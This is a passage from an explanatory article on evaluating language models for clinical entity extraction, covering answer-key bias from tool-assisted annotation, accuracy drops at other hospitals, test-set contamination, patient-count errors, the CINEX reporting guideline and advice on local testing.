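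Even a few mistakes shared by GPT-4o and the annotator could change the ranking. The best of the other models, Llama 3.1 405B, scored 94.7%. If GPT-4o and the annotator made the same mistakes on 1% of the answers, and Llama got all of those right, GPT-4o's true accuracy would be 95.1% and Llama's 95.7%.

Balasubramanian and colleagues acknowledge that the key favours both GPT-4o and the annotator. They argue that a model and a person work so differently that any mistakes they share would mostly come from chance, or from poor data that would affect every model. This is plausible for slips such as a misread number, but less convincing for mistakes caused by unclear instructions. For example, the study's data dictionary did not specify which section of a report to follow when two sections gave different tumour sizes, and a person and a model could easily choose the same one. The other models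 might have chosen it too, in which case the ranking would be unaffected but all the scores would be too high.

The physician could also consult a separate copy of GPT-4o while settling the disagreements. That copy was not told where the answers came from either, but it would tend to produce the same interpretation of a difficult passage as the first copy.

The method still has two advantages. The annotator saw no suggestions, so anchoring could not affect the initial answers, and the physician had to review only 8% of them. But nobody checked the 3,884 answers on which the model and the annotator agreed.

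### Llama 3 and a key based on Amazon's tool

Hospitals are likely to encounter a different arrangement, in which a commercial tool annotates the notes, clinicians correct the annotations, and researchers use the corrected annotations to train and test another model. *Beyond the Basics*, by Win, Basilakis and colleagues (2026), includes all of these steps.

Win and colleagues wanted finer categories than the usual problems, tests and treatments, so they defined 18 entity types, inspired by the level of detail in Amazon Comprehend Medical. The types include generic and brand names of drugs, tobacco use, body sites, and separate types for the time of a diagnosis, a test or a medication. Amazon's tool first annotated 310 discharge summaries from an i2b2 collection, and medical professionals with experience of clinical notes then reviewed and refined the annotations.

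The researchers used 190 summaries with 14,235 entities for training and 120 summaries with 12,007 entities for testing. They ran Llama 3 8B Instruct in three ways. A prediction counted as correct if its text and type matched the answer key and its position was within two characters of the position in the key.

| Method | F1 (%) | Predictions with a type outside the schema |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and definitions only | 18.13 | 7.75% |
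| Six similar examples in the prompt | 45.61 | 1.67% |
| Fine-tuned on the training summaries | 81.24 | under 0.1% |

This comparison is cleaner than most because it uses one model throughout, so differences between models can't explain the gains. The fine-tuned model scored well on common types such as generic drug names (93.2) and tobacco use (95.2), and lower on recreational drug use (60.8).

The paper does not report agreement between the reviewers, so it is unclear how consistently they applied the 18 types. It also does not report how Amazon's tool scored against the finished key, which would show how much the reviewers changed. No part of the test set was annotated without suggestions, so the key cannot be compared with unassisted annotation.

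Agreement between reviewers is not enough on its own to validate a tool-assisted answer key. For *Med7* (2020), a model that extracts drug information, two annotators accepted or corrected suggestions from an earlier version of the model. Their agreement was 0.989 with each other but only 0.924 with the existing n2c2 key. They may have understood the guidelines differently from the n2c2 annotators, or the suggestions may have biased both of them in the same way.

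A high score for the tool itself, such as 0.95, could mean either that it was very accurate on these notes or that the reviewers corrected too little. A score of 0.50 would mean that the reviewers changed a great deal and that the key depends much less on the tool's output. A score that low is quite possible, since Amazon's tool found only 55% of the diseases and symptoms that nurses had marked in the vendor comparison described earlier.

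Fine-tuning may have trained Llama to reproduce some of the tool's tendencies. Suppose Amazon's tool often leaves "left" out of the names of body sites, and the reviewers accept the shorter version, although they would have included the word themselves. The annotations for both the training and test summaries would then share this pattern. The fine-tuned model would learn it from the training summaries and score higher on the test summaries as a result. A model given only instructions would have no information about the pattern and would be marked wrong each time it included "left". The worked examples also came from the training summaries, so they would convey a little of the same pattern.

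Omissions work in the same way. If the tool and the reviewers regularly overlook a kind of phrase, the fine-tuned model learns to ignore it. Without fine-tuning, Llama had higher recall than precision and marked many entities that were not in the key. Win and colleagues call this over-prediction. Most of it probably was, but some of the extra entities could be real ones that are missing from the key. A clinician could find out by checking a few hundred of them.

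The tool's tendencies are unlikely to explain most of the 63-point gap between instructions alone and fine-tuning. In the invented example, a model that had learned the assisted key perfectly would beat a perfect extractor by only 0.08. So fine-tuning probably does work far better than prompting for this schema. The 81.24 figure is less certain because it measures agreement with clinicians who had seen Amazon's suggestions. Agreement with clinicians who had not seen them could be several points lower.

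### The evaluated model or another tool?

If annotators see suggestions from a model under evaluation, as they did with GPT-4 in the crowdworker experiment, the resulting answer key gives that model an advantage over all the others. Born and colleagues revised a key with their own company's system and acknowledge that this favours the system.

If the suggestions came from a third-party tool, as in Win and colleagues' study, the evaluated model gets no direct advantage. A prompted model can lose points if its errors differ from the tool's. But a model can score higher if it was trained on the corrected annotations or happens to make the same errors as the tool.

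The best measurements of both effects come from grammar, not medicine. In *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) had people annotate 360 English sentences by marking, for each word, which other word it depends on and how. They used two programs for this task, called Turbo and RBG, and made three answer keys for the same sentences. For the first key, one person annotated a sentence from nothing and another corrected the result. For the other two, people corrected the output of Turbo or of RBG. The annotators were five trained students with months of experience, and none of them knew whether they were correcting a person or a program. These are the percentages of words that each program got right:

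| Answer key | Turbo | RBG |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected human annotations | 82.3 | 82.1 |
| Corrected Turbo output | 89.2 | 84.9 |
| Corrected RBG output | 84.4 | 87.9 |

The programs scored almost the same on the human key. On each of the other keys, the program that had supplied the suggestions led by three to four points. A researcher who had only one of those other keys would have declared that program the clear winner.

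Each program also scored two to three points higher on the key made by correcting the other program's output than on the human key. Both programs had learned from the same training data and made some of the same errors, and some of these shared errors remained in the key after correction.

The assisted keys produced higher scores, but students preferred the human key in 57% to 64% of the cases where the two differed. For each sentence, Berzak and colleagues had the fifth student compare the differing answers without knowing which key each came from. The preference for the human key was strongest, at 74% to 85%, where a reviewer had approved an answer that only one program gave. Where both programs had given the same answer, the students were much closer to evenly split.

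Berzak and colleagues therefore suggest showing annotators only the suggestions that several programs agree on and leaving the rest of the text unmarked. In clinical notes, this would remove many wrong suggestions, but annotators might still overlook entities in the unmarked text.

Different language models may also share errors. In the crowdworker experiment, Llama's F1 was 0.62 when Schroeder and colleagues used GPT-4's labels as the key, compared with 0.44 on the key from unassisted people, so Llama's labels were closer to GPT-4's than to the annotators'. Using one language model for pre-annotation and testing another would therefore not remove the bias completely.

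### Designs that would reveal the bias

The most direct test is to have people annotate some of the test notes without suggestions, then score every model on those notes against both the assisted and unassisted keys. The annotators should not have seen the tool's output for the same notes. They will also overlook some entities, so all the scores may fall, and the useful comparison is how far each model's score falls. In the invented example, the tool's score drops from 0.86 to 0.73 on the unassisted key, while the score of the equally accurate program with different errors stays almost the same.

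This test can detect both kinds of bias. If accuracy drops much more for the model that supplied the suggestions than for its competitors, the assisted key favoured that model. If a third-party tool supplied them, a larger drop for the fine-tuned version of a model than for the original version would suggest that the fine-tuned version had learned the tool's annotation patterns.

A small number of notes would be enough. Win and colleagues' test summaries contain about 100 entities each, so 20 of them would give roughly 2,000. Errors within a note tend to be similar, so the result would be less precise than one from 2,000 independent entities, but a ten-point drop should still be obvious.

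To test for third-party bias more specifically, researchers can list the tool's mistakes on the unassisted notes and count how many the evaluated model repeats before and after fine-tuning. If Llama repeated 10% of Amazon's mistakes before training and 40% afterwards, it would almost certainly have learned the additional mistakes from the key.

A project with two pre-annotation tools can copy Berzak and colleagues' design by having separate reviewers correct each tool's output on the same notes. If each tool scores best on the key made from its own output, the suggestions have influenced the reviewers. Without a third key from unassisted annotators, though, this design can't detect errors that both tools make.

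None of these comparisons shows which key is right. To find out, an expert has to judge the differences without knowing where each version came from, as the students did for the grammar keys. Suggestions can also improve a key, so if the expert usually prefers the assisted version, the higher score may be the more accurate one.

An answer key built from agreement, like the one for the breast cancer reports, should be checked for errors in the answers that nobody disputed. A physician could redo a random sample of these extractions without seeing the agreed answers. If the physician found no errors in 300 undisputed answers, the error rate among all such answers would very probably be below 1%.

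Projects that can't run any of these tests can still limit the effect on measured accuracy by using the tool's suggestions only for the training notes and annotating the test notes from scratch. A model trained this way may still learn the tool's tendencies, but these will usually count as errors on the test notes.

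## Do the scores hold for other hospitals' notes and in real use?

Models usually score lower on notes from another source. In one Japanese test, a fine-tuned language model's exact-match F1 for disease names was 0.09 lower on hospital-style progress notes than on published case reports, and an encoder's was 0.14 lower. Even when the score doesn't fall, a model that is accurate on average may still count far too many patients with one condition and too few with another.

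### Why accuracy drops at another hospital

A model trained on one hospital's notes learns that hospital's writing habits as well as the task. At Inselspital in Bern, for example, clinicians often describe a stroke patient's other illnesses in a risk-factor section instead of listing each one as a diagnosis. *Comorbidity Classification from Clinical Free-Text using Large Language Models* tested a language model fine-tuned on Bern notes to recognise such illnesses. The model's macro-averaged F1 was 0.92 on notes from Bern and 0.88 on 250 US discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV.

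Abbreviations and wording also differ between hospitals. In *Why Do Self-Harm Prediction Models Struggle to Generalise?* (2026), a model for detecting self-harm in emergency triage notes scored 0.85 at one Australian hospital and 0.78 at another that serves rural communities. (The score combines precision and recall across all decision thresholds.)

The drop can be much larger. *Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM for ICD-10-CM coding* compared models that assign diagnosis codes to patient records. The language model BioMistral had an F1 of 0.754 during live use at one hospital and 0.620 at a second, where clinicians wrote notes in a different style and filled in different sections. BERT's F1 fell from 0.421 to 0.115.

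These three systems assign labels or codes to whole texts, so scores may drop by a different amount for entity extraction. Software that finds identifying details in notes is a closer comparison. In *SHIELD* (2026), an encoder trained on one collection scored 0.94 for dates and 0.99 for phone numbers on another collection, but only 0.02 for hospital names. Phone numbers look much the same everywhere, but each hospital's notes mention different local institutions.

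Different labelling rules may also have contributed to the 0.02, because the researchers had to convert the other collection's "vendor" label to "hospital". Notes from a new hospital often come with new guidelines, which can change the score even if the output stays the same, as in the knee-pain example.

### Japanese case reports and progress notes

Shimizu, Nishiyama and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Cross-Hospital Deployment of Natural Language Processing Systems*, kept the guidelines the same and changed only the type of text. They used 148 published case reports and 100 progress notes, and marked disease names in both. They fine-tuned BERT and a Japanese version of LLaMA-3.1 with 8 billion parameters on one type of text, then tested them on both. These are the exact F1 scores, averaged over three training runs:

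| Training text | Test text | LLaMA-3.1 | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case reports | Case reports | 0.784 | 0.737 |
| Case reports | Progress notes | 0.698 | 0.598 |
| Progress notes | Progress notes | 0.819 | 0.797 |
| Progress notes | Case reports | 0.672 | 0.555 |

LLaMA did better than BERT in every test, and its lead was at least about twice as large on the unfamiliar type of text. English notes show the same pattern. Hu, Zuo and colleagues found that the generative model's lead grew on notes from a source not in the training data. In *Toward Federated Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026), language models had an F1 about 4% higher than BERT's on familiar notes and about 16% higher on one outside collection.

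BERT's score fell further than LLaMA's on the progress notes because it marked too many terms as diseases. Its recall was slightly higher (0.707 against 0.689 for LLaMA), but its precision was only 0.518, compared with 0.708 for LLaMA. It marked "tumor markers" and "platelets" as diseases, and in one sentence it marked "Hb8", a fragment of a haemoglobin reading, but missed the nutritional disorder next to it.

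Prompted models lost less because they had not learned from either type of text. OpenAI's GPT-4o, with guidelines and one annotated note in its prompt, scored 0.534 on case reports and 0.499 on progress notes. BERT still scored higher on progress notes despite its large drop, so a small drop is a poor reason to choose a model whose accuracy was low to begin with.

Shimizu and colleagues had ten physicians each rewrite the same ten exam-style cases as progress notes, in the style they use at work, instead of using real patient records. This let them separate the effect of the writer from the effect of the disease. LLaMA's accuracy varied little between physicians but fell sharply on some cases, so a hospital that tests a model in one specialty may learn little about how it would do in another.

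The 0.819 and 0.797 may also be inflated, because the same ten cases appeared in both the training and test portions of the progress notes unless the researchers kept whole cases apart. Real notes from another hospital may contain pasted text and unfamiliar templates, and may be annotated under other guidelines, so scores could drop more there than in this test.

### Public test notes in the training data

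Many published tests use notes that outsiders can obtain, so a model may have been trained on those notes, or even on the answer key. Researchers call this contamination. It can raise a score without making the model better at extracting entities from new notes.

Contamination is hard to detect. In the University of Washington thesis *Evaluating and Enhancing Large Language Models (LLMs) in the Clinical Domain*, Fu (2025) reviewed 50 papers on detection methods and tested several of the methods on models with known training data. For each dataset, Fu checked whether a method could tell up to 1,000 texts in the training data apart from up to 1,000 similar texts outside it. A score of 50 is no better than guessing, and 100 is perfect.

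The methods averaged between 49 and 53 for texts from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, but sometimes scored much higher for texts from fine-tuning. One method uses perplexity, which is low when a model assigns high probability to the words of a text. On Fu's medical model, BioMistral-NLU, this method scored 99.4 on a 2012 i2b2 collection but only 58.9 on MTSamples, although the model had trained on both.

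The methods can also give false alarms. When Fu compared texts from different sources, the results mostly reflected which source had more predictable language rather than which texts the model had trained on. A positive result may therefore only mean that a test set's notes are repetitive, and a negative result is weak evidence that the model did not train on them. The thesis does not estimate how many clinical test sets are contaminated.

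Fu trained BioMistral-NLU on 33 public datasets and listed them. They include MTSamples and collections from several i2b2 and n2c2 competitions. Anyone who later tests the model on one of those collections has to check which notes Fu used for training. Commercial developers rarely publish such a list. In October 2024, Fu found that none of the top ten models on a public leaderboard had fully disclosed training data.

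*EarlyDx* (2026) looked for signs that models had memorised text from MIMIC by giving them the first half of the findings in a radiology report and asking them to continue it. Two commercial models reproduced a few ten-token sequences from the real reports, and the longest match was 12 tokens. Radiologists use many stock phrases, so matches this short do not establish that the models had memorised the reports, but the researchers could not rule out that the models had seen them before.

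A hospital can largely avoid this problem by testing on its own notes, as long as nobody has published them or given them to a model developer for training.

### Open models and hospital patients in Calgary

*A Large Language Model Leaderboard for Clinical Note Entity Extraction* (Martin, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether open models could use real, unpublished notes to reproduce the results of an earlier chart review. The review covered 10,659 adults admitted to a Calgary hospital between 2017 and 2022. Reviewers had read each patient's record and noted any comorbidities, meaning illnesses besides the main one.

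The researchers report sensitivity, which is another name for recall, and positive predictive value, which is another name for precision. The first two columns of figures are their averages across conditions, and the other two follow from them:

| Model | Recall | Precision | F1 | Patients flagged per 100 who have a condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 243 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 137 |
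| Phi-4 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 105 |

The last column is recall divided by precision, times 100. Llama-3-70B has a slightly higher F1 than Phi-4, but it would overstate the number of patients by 37%, compared with 5% for Phi-4. Phi-4's total would be more accurate partly because the patients it misses offset the ones it wrongly includes. Llama-3-70B would be the better choice for a study that needs to find nearly every patient and can check the list by hand.

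These ratios are approximate because they treat the averages as scores for a single condition. Martin and colleagues write that results varied considerably between conditions and that each model had its own quirks, but they do not name the conditions or give a score for each. They conclude that models can already replace some administrative data. That is plausible for conditions where both precision and recall are high, but readers can't identify those conditions from the averages.

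Patient-level scores like these are not comparable with the span-level scores in most extraction studies. A model has to find only one mention to identify a patient correctly, and wrong boundaries matter less. If a patient's record has five mentions, a model that finds 70% of mentions will find at least one of them 99.8% of the time, assuming its misses are independent.

False positives, by contrast, accumulate across a record. If a model wrongly reports diabetes in 1% of the notes of people who do not have it, a person with 50 notes has about a 39% chance of at least one false report. A single misread mention of a denied symptom or a relative's illness can put the wrong person on the list. This accumulation could help explain why both Llama models had very high recall but much lower precision.

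### A good F1 and a wrong patient count

An invented hospital shows how errors can cancel out in the total but not in the separate conditions. It has 2,000 patients and uses a model to count those with hypertension, depression and dementia:

| Condition | Patients who have it | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Model's count | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypertension | 600 | 560 | 40 | 600 | 0.93 |
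| Depression | 200 | 190 | 110 | 300 | 0.76 |
| Dementia | 200 | 90 | 10 | 100 | 0.60 |
| All three | 1,000 | 840 | 160 | 1,000 | 0.84 |

The overall F1 is 0.84, with equal precision and recall, and the total count is exactly right. But the model overcounts depression by half and finds fewer than half of the patients with dementia. Although the two conditions are equally common, the model's counts would make depression look three times as common as dementia.

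If the hospital knows the precision and recall for each condition, it can correct each count by multiplying it by precision and dividing by recall. For dementia, 100 × 0.90 / 0.45 gives the true figure of 200. This corrects the total but doesn't identify the 110 missing patients, so it wouldn't help the hospital offer them treatment.

The correction may also fail at other hospitals. Suppose a second hospital has 2,000 patients, only 50 of them with depression, and the model has the same error rates as at the first. It finds 95% of the patients with depression, or about 48, and wrongly flags 6.1% of the others, or about 119. The total is 167, more than three times the true number. The first hospital's correction reduces it to 111, still more than double the true number. Precision drops from 0.63 to 0.29 only because depression is rarer at the second hospital.

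### Cancer researchers with an extraction tool

Extraction can also fail to meet researchers' needs even when the model reads each note correctly. For *"I Know Where to Look," But Does the LLM?* (2026), Sivaraman, Turnham and colleagues spent eight months developing a tool, Libretto, with nine researchers, most of them clinicians, from seven cancer research teams at two academic health systems. These researchers used Libretto to define 14 extraction tasks on real patient records, with OpenAI's GPT-5 mini as the model.

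Only two of the 14 tasks went smoothly, and both allowed free-text answers. One was listing the signs of neurofibromatosis, a genetic disease that causes tumours, and the other was finding out why patients had not had a colonoscopy. In the second task, the model inferred from an address that a patient lived in temporary housing, which could make it harder to schedule the procedure.

Cancer stage was one of the hardest items to extract, although one researcher had expected it to be simple. A patient's stage can change over time, and different specialists may describe it differently. One researcher wanted the stage at diagnosis and at the latest visit, but the model could not reliably match each stage to the right time. The team had to process the output with separate code.

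The tool gave experts no good way to specify which sources they trusted. One researcher took the date of diagnosis only from surgical or pathology specimens because doctors' notes were sometimes wrong. Another wanted the stage from the diagnostic section of a pathology report, not the clinical history, but not every report had these sections. A model that extracted the stage from both sections would have read the report correctly but still given the researcher two conflicting answers.

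Other tasks required evidence from several notes. To decide whether a cancer had come back, for example, a researcher might compare a scan, a biopsy and a doctor's assessment. Libretto instead processed pieces of text separately and returned every result it found. In one early attempt, it produced over 300 results for a single patient, most of them redundant. Four of the 14 tasks still had at least one unresolved problem at the end of the study.

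The researchers also found the prompts hard to control. Libretto could write full instructions from a short request, but it repeated rules across the prompt, the list of fields and the examples. If a researcher changed a rule in one place, the old version remained in the others. Most researchers came to rely on this feature, even though they could not easily see why its instructions went wrong.

Sivaraman and colleagues saw no invented information in any project, and participants generally thought the output was good, but nobody measured accuracy against independent annotations. Some participants checked a few patients at a time and revised the prompt until the results looked right. This improves the prompt but doesn't show how accurate it is on the remaining patients. The participants were also co-authors who had helped design the tool, which may have made their opinions of its output more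 favourable.

GPT-5 mini is a small model from 2025, and a stronger one that could process a whole record at once might solve the problems with dates and multiple notes. The researchers would still need to decide which source to trust when two disagree. A benchmark with one answer key for each note does not test whether a hospital has made that decision or explained it to the model.

### What the CINEX guideline asks studies to report

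Readers can judge whether a published score is likely to apply elsewhere only if the study describes its notes, annotations and scoring. *The consensus-based CINEX guideline for reporting clinical information extraction studies* (Reichenpfader, Zaghir and colleagues, 2026) lists 29 things that every such study should report. The list came from three rounds of surveys, with 20 experts in the first and 12 in the last.

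Several of the items would help a hospital compare its own situation with the study's:

| Part of the study | What CINEX asks for |
|---|---|
| Entity types | A definition of each type, and how the system handles negation, uncertainty, time and family members |
| Model | Software version and settings, and the exact prompts and how the researchers developed them |
| Notes | The hospital, department, country, language, period and type of note, and whom the patients represent |
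| Annotation | Whether people, software or both made the annotations, and in what order; the annotators' background and training; the guidelines; and agreement |
| Results | Scores for each entity type as well as the average, with formulas, and an analysis of errors |
| Other hospitals | Results from an independent institution, or a statement that their absence is a limitation |

The Calgary abstract gives only averages across conditions, so it would not meet CINEX's requirement for separate scores. The item on annotation order would show whether annotators had corrected a tool's output, but CINEX does not require a comparison with annotations made without the tool. It also has no specific item on whether test notes may have been in a model's training data.

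Reichenpfader and colleagues describe these as minimum requirements for reporting, not a standard for good research. A study could meet all of them and still use a poor answer key, as long as it described the key fully. Nobody has yet applied the list to existing studies to see whether it separates well-reported studies from poorly reported ones. Nine of the 20 experts were based in Switzerland, and some of the voters also co-wrote the guideline.

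### Testing a model locally

A hospital planning to use a model still has to test it on a sample of its own notes. The sample should cover every department and type of note the hospital will use the model for, since accuracy can fall sharply from one disease to another. Invented notes are not a substitute for this sample. *Practical Guide to Large Language Models for Information Extraction* uses them to teach the method but warns that they cannot reproduce the ambiguity and variety of real records.

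The same guide recommends using one set of notes to develop the prompt and a separate set for the final evaluation. If staff adjust the prompt after seeing errors in the final set, the score on that set will be too high, and they will need new notes for a fair test.

The annotators should work without seeing any model's output, because they may accept its errors and leave them in the answer key. At least two people should annotate part of the sample independently, so that the hospital knows how often its own staff agree. The guidelines should reflect what the hospital needs, even if they differ from those of the public collections.

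The hospital should calculate precision and recall for each category, and per patient as well as per span if it plans to count patients. These figures are less certain when there are fewer examples. If a model finds 90 of 100 drug allergies, the margin of error on its recall is about six percentage points either way. With 25 allergies and the same recall, it would be about 12 points. The real uncertainty is probably larger because errors tend to cluster in the same notes.

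A random sample may contain very few patients with a rare condition, so the hospital can sample separately from the patients the model flagged and those it did not, then weight the results by the size of each group. Checking only the flagged patients would measure precision but not how many patients the model missed.

Exact and relaxed scores are most useful together. If exact F1 is 0.60 and relaxed F1 is 0.90, most of the errors involve boundaries, and a clearer rule in the prompt may fix them. If both are near 0.60, the model is missing entities, adding wrong ones or confusing their types, and someone needs to read the errors to find out which.

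The hospital should repeat the test whenever the model changes, including when a supplier updates a commercial service. Published results are a poor substitute because they usually describe older models. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) found that by mid-2026, the newest model named in a medical study was on average about 18 months old at publication. Nearly a third of the studies that named a model did not specify the version.

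To re-test, staff can run the old and new versions on the same blind sample and review the cases where the answers differ. They should compare the scores for each category, because a new version could raise the overall F1 and still miss more allergies. They should also add recent notes from time to time, since a new template or record system can lower accuracy even if the model stays the same.
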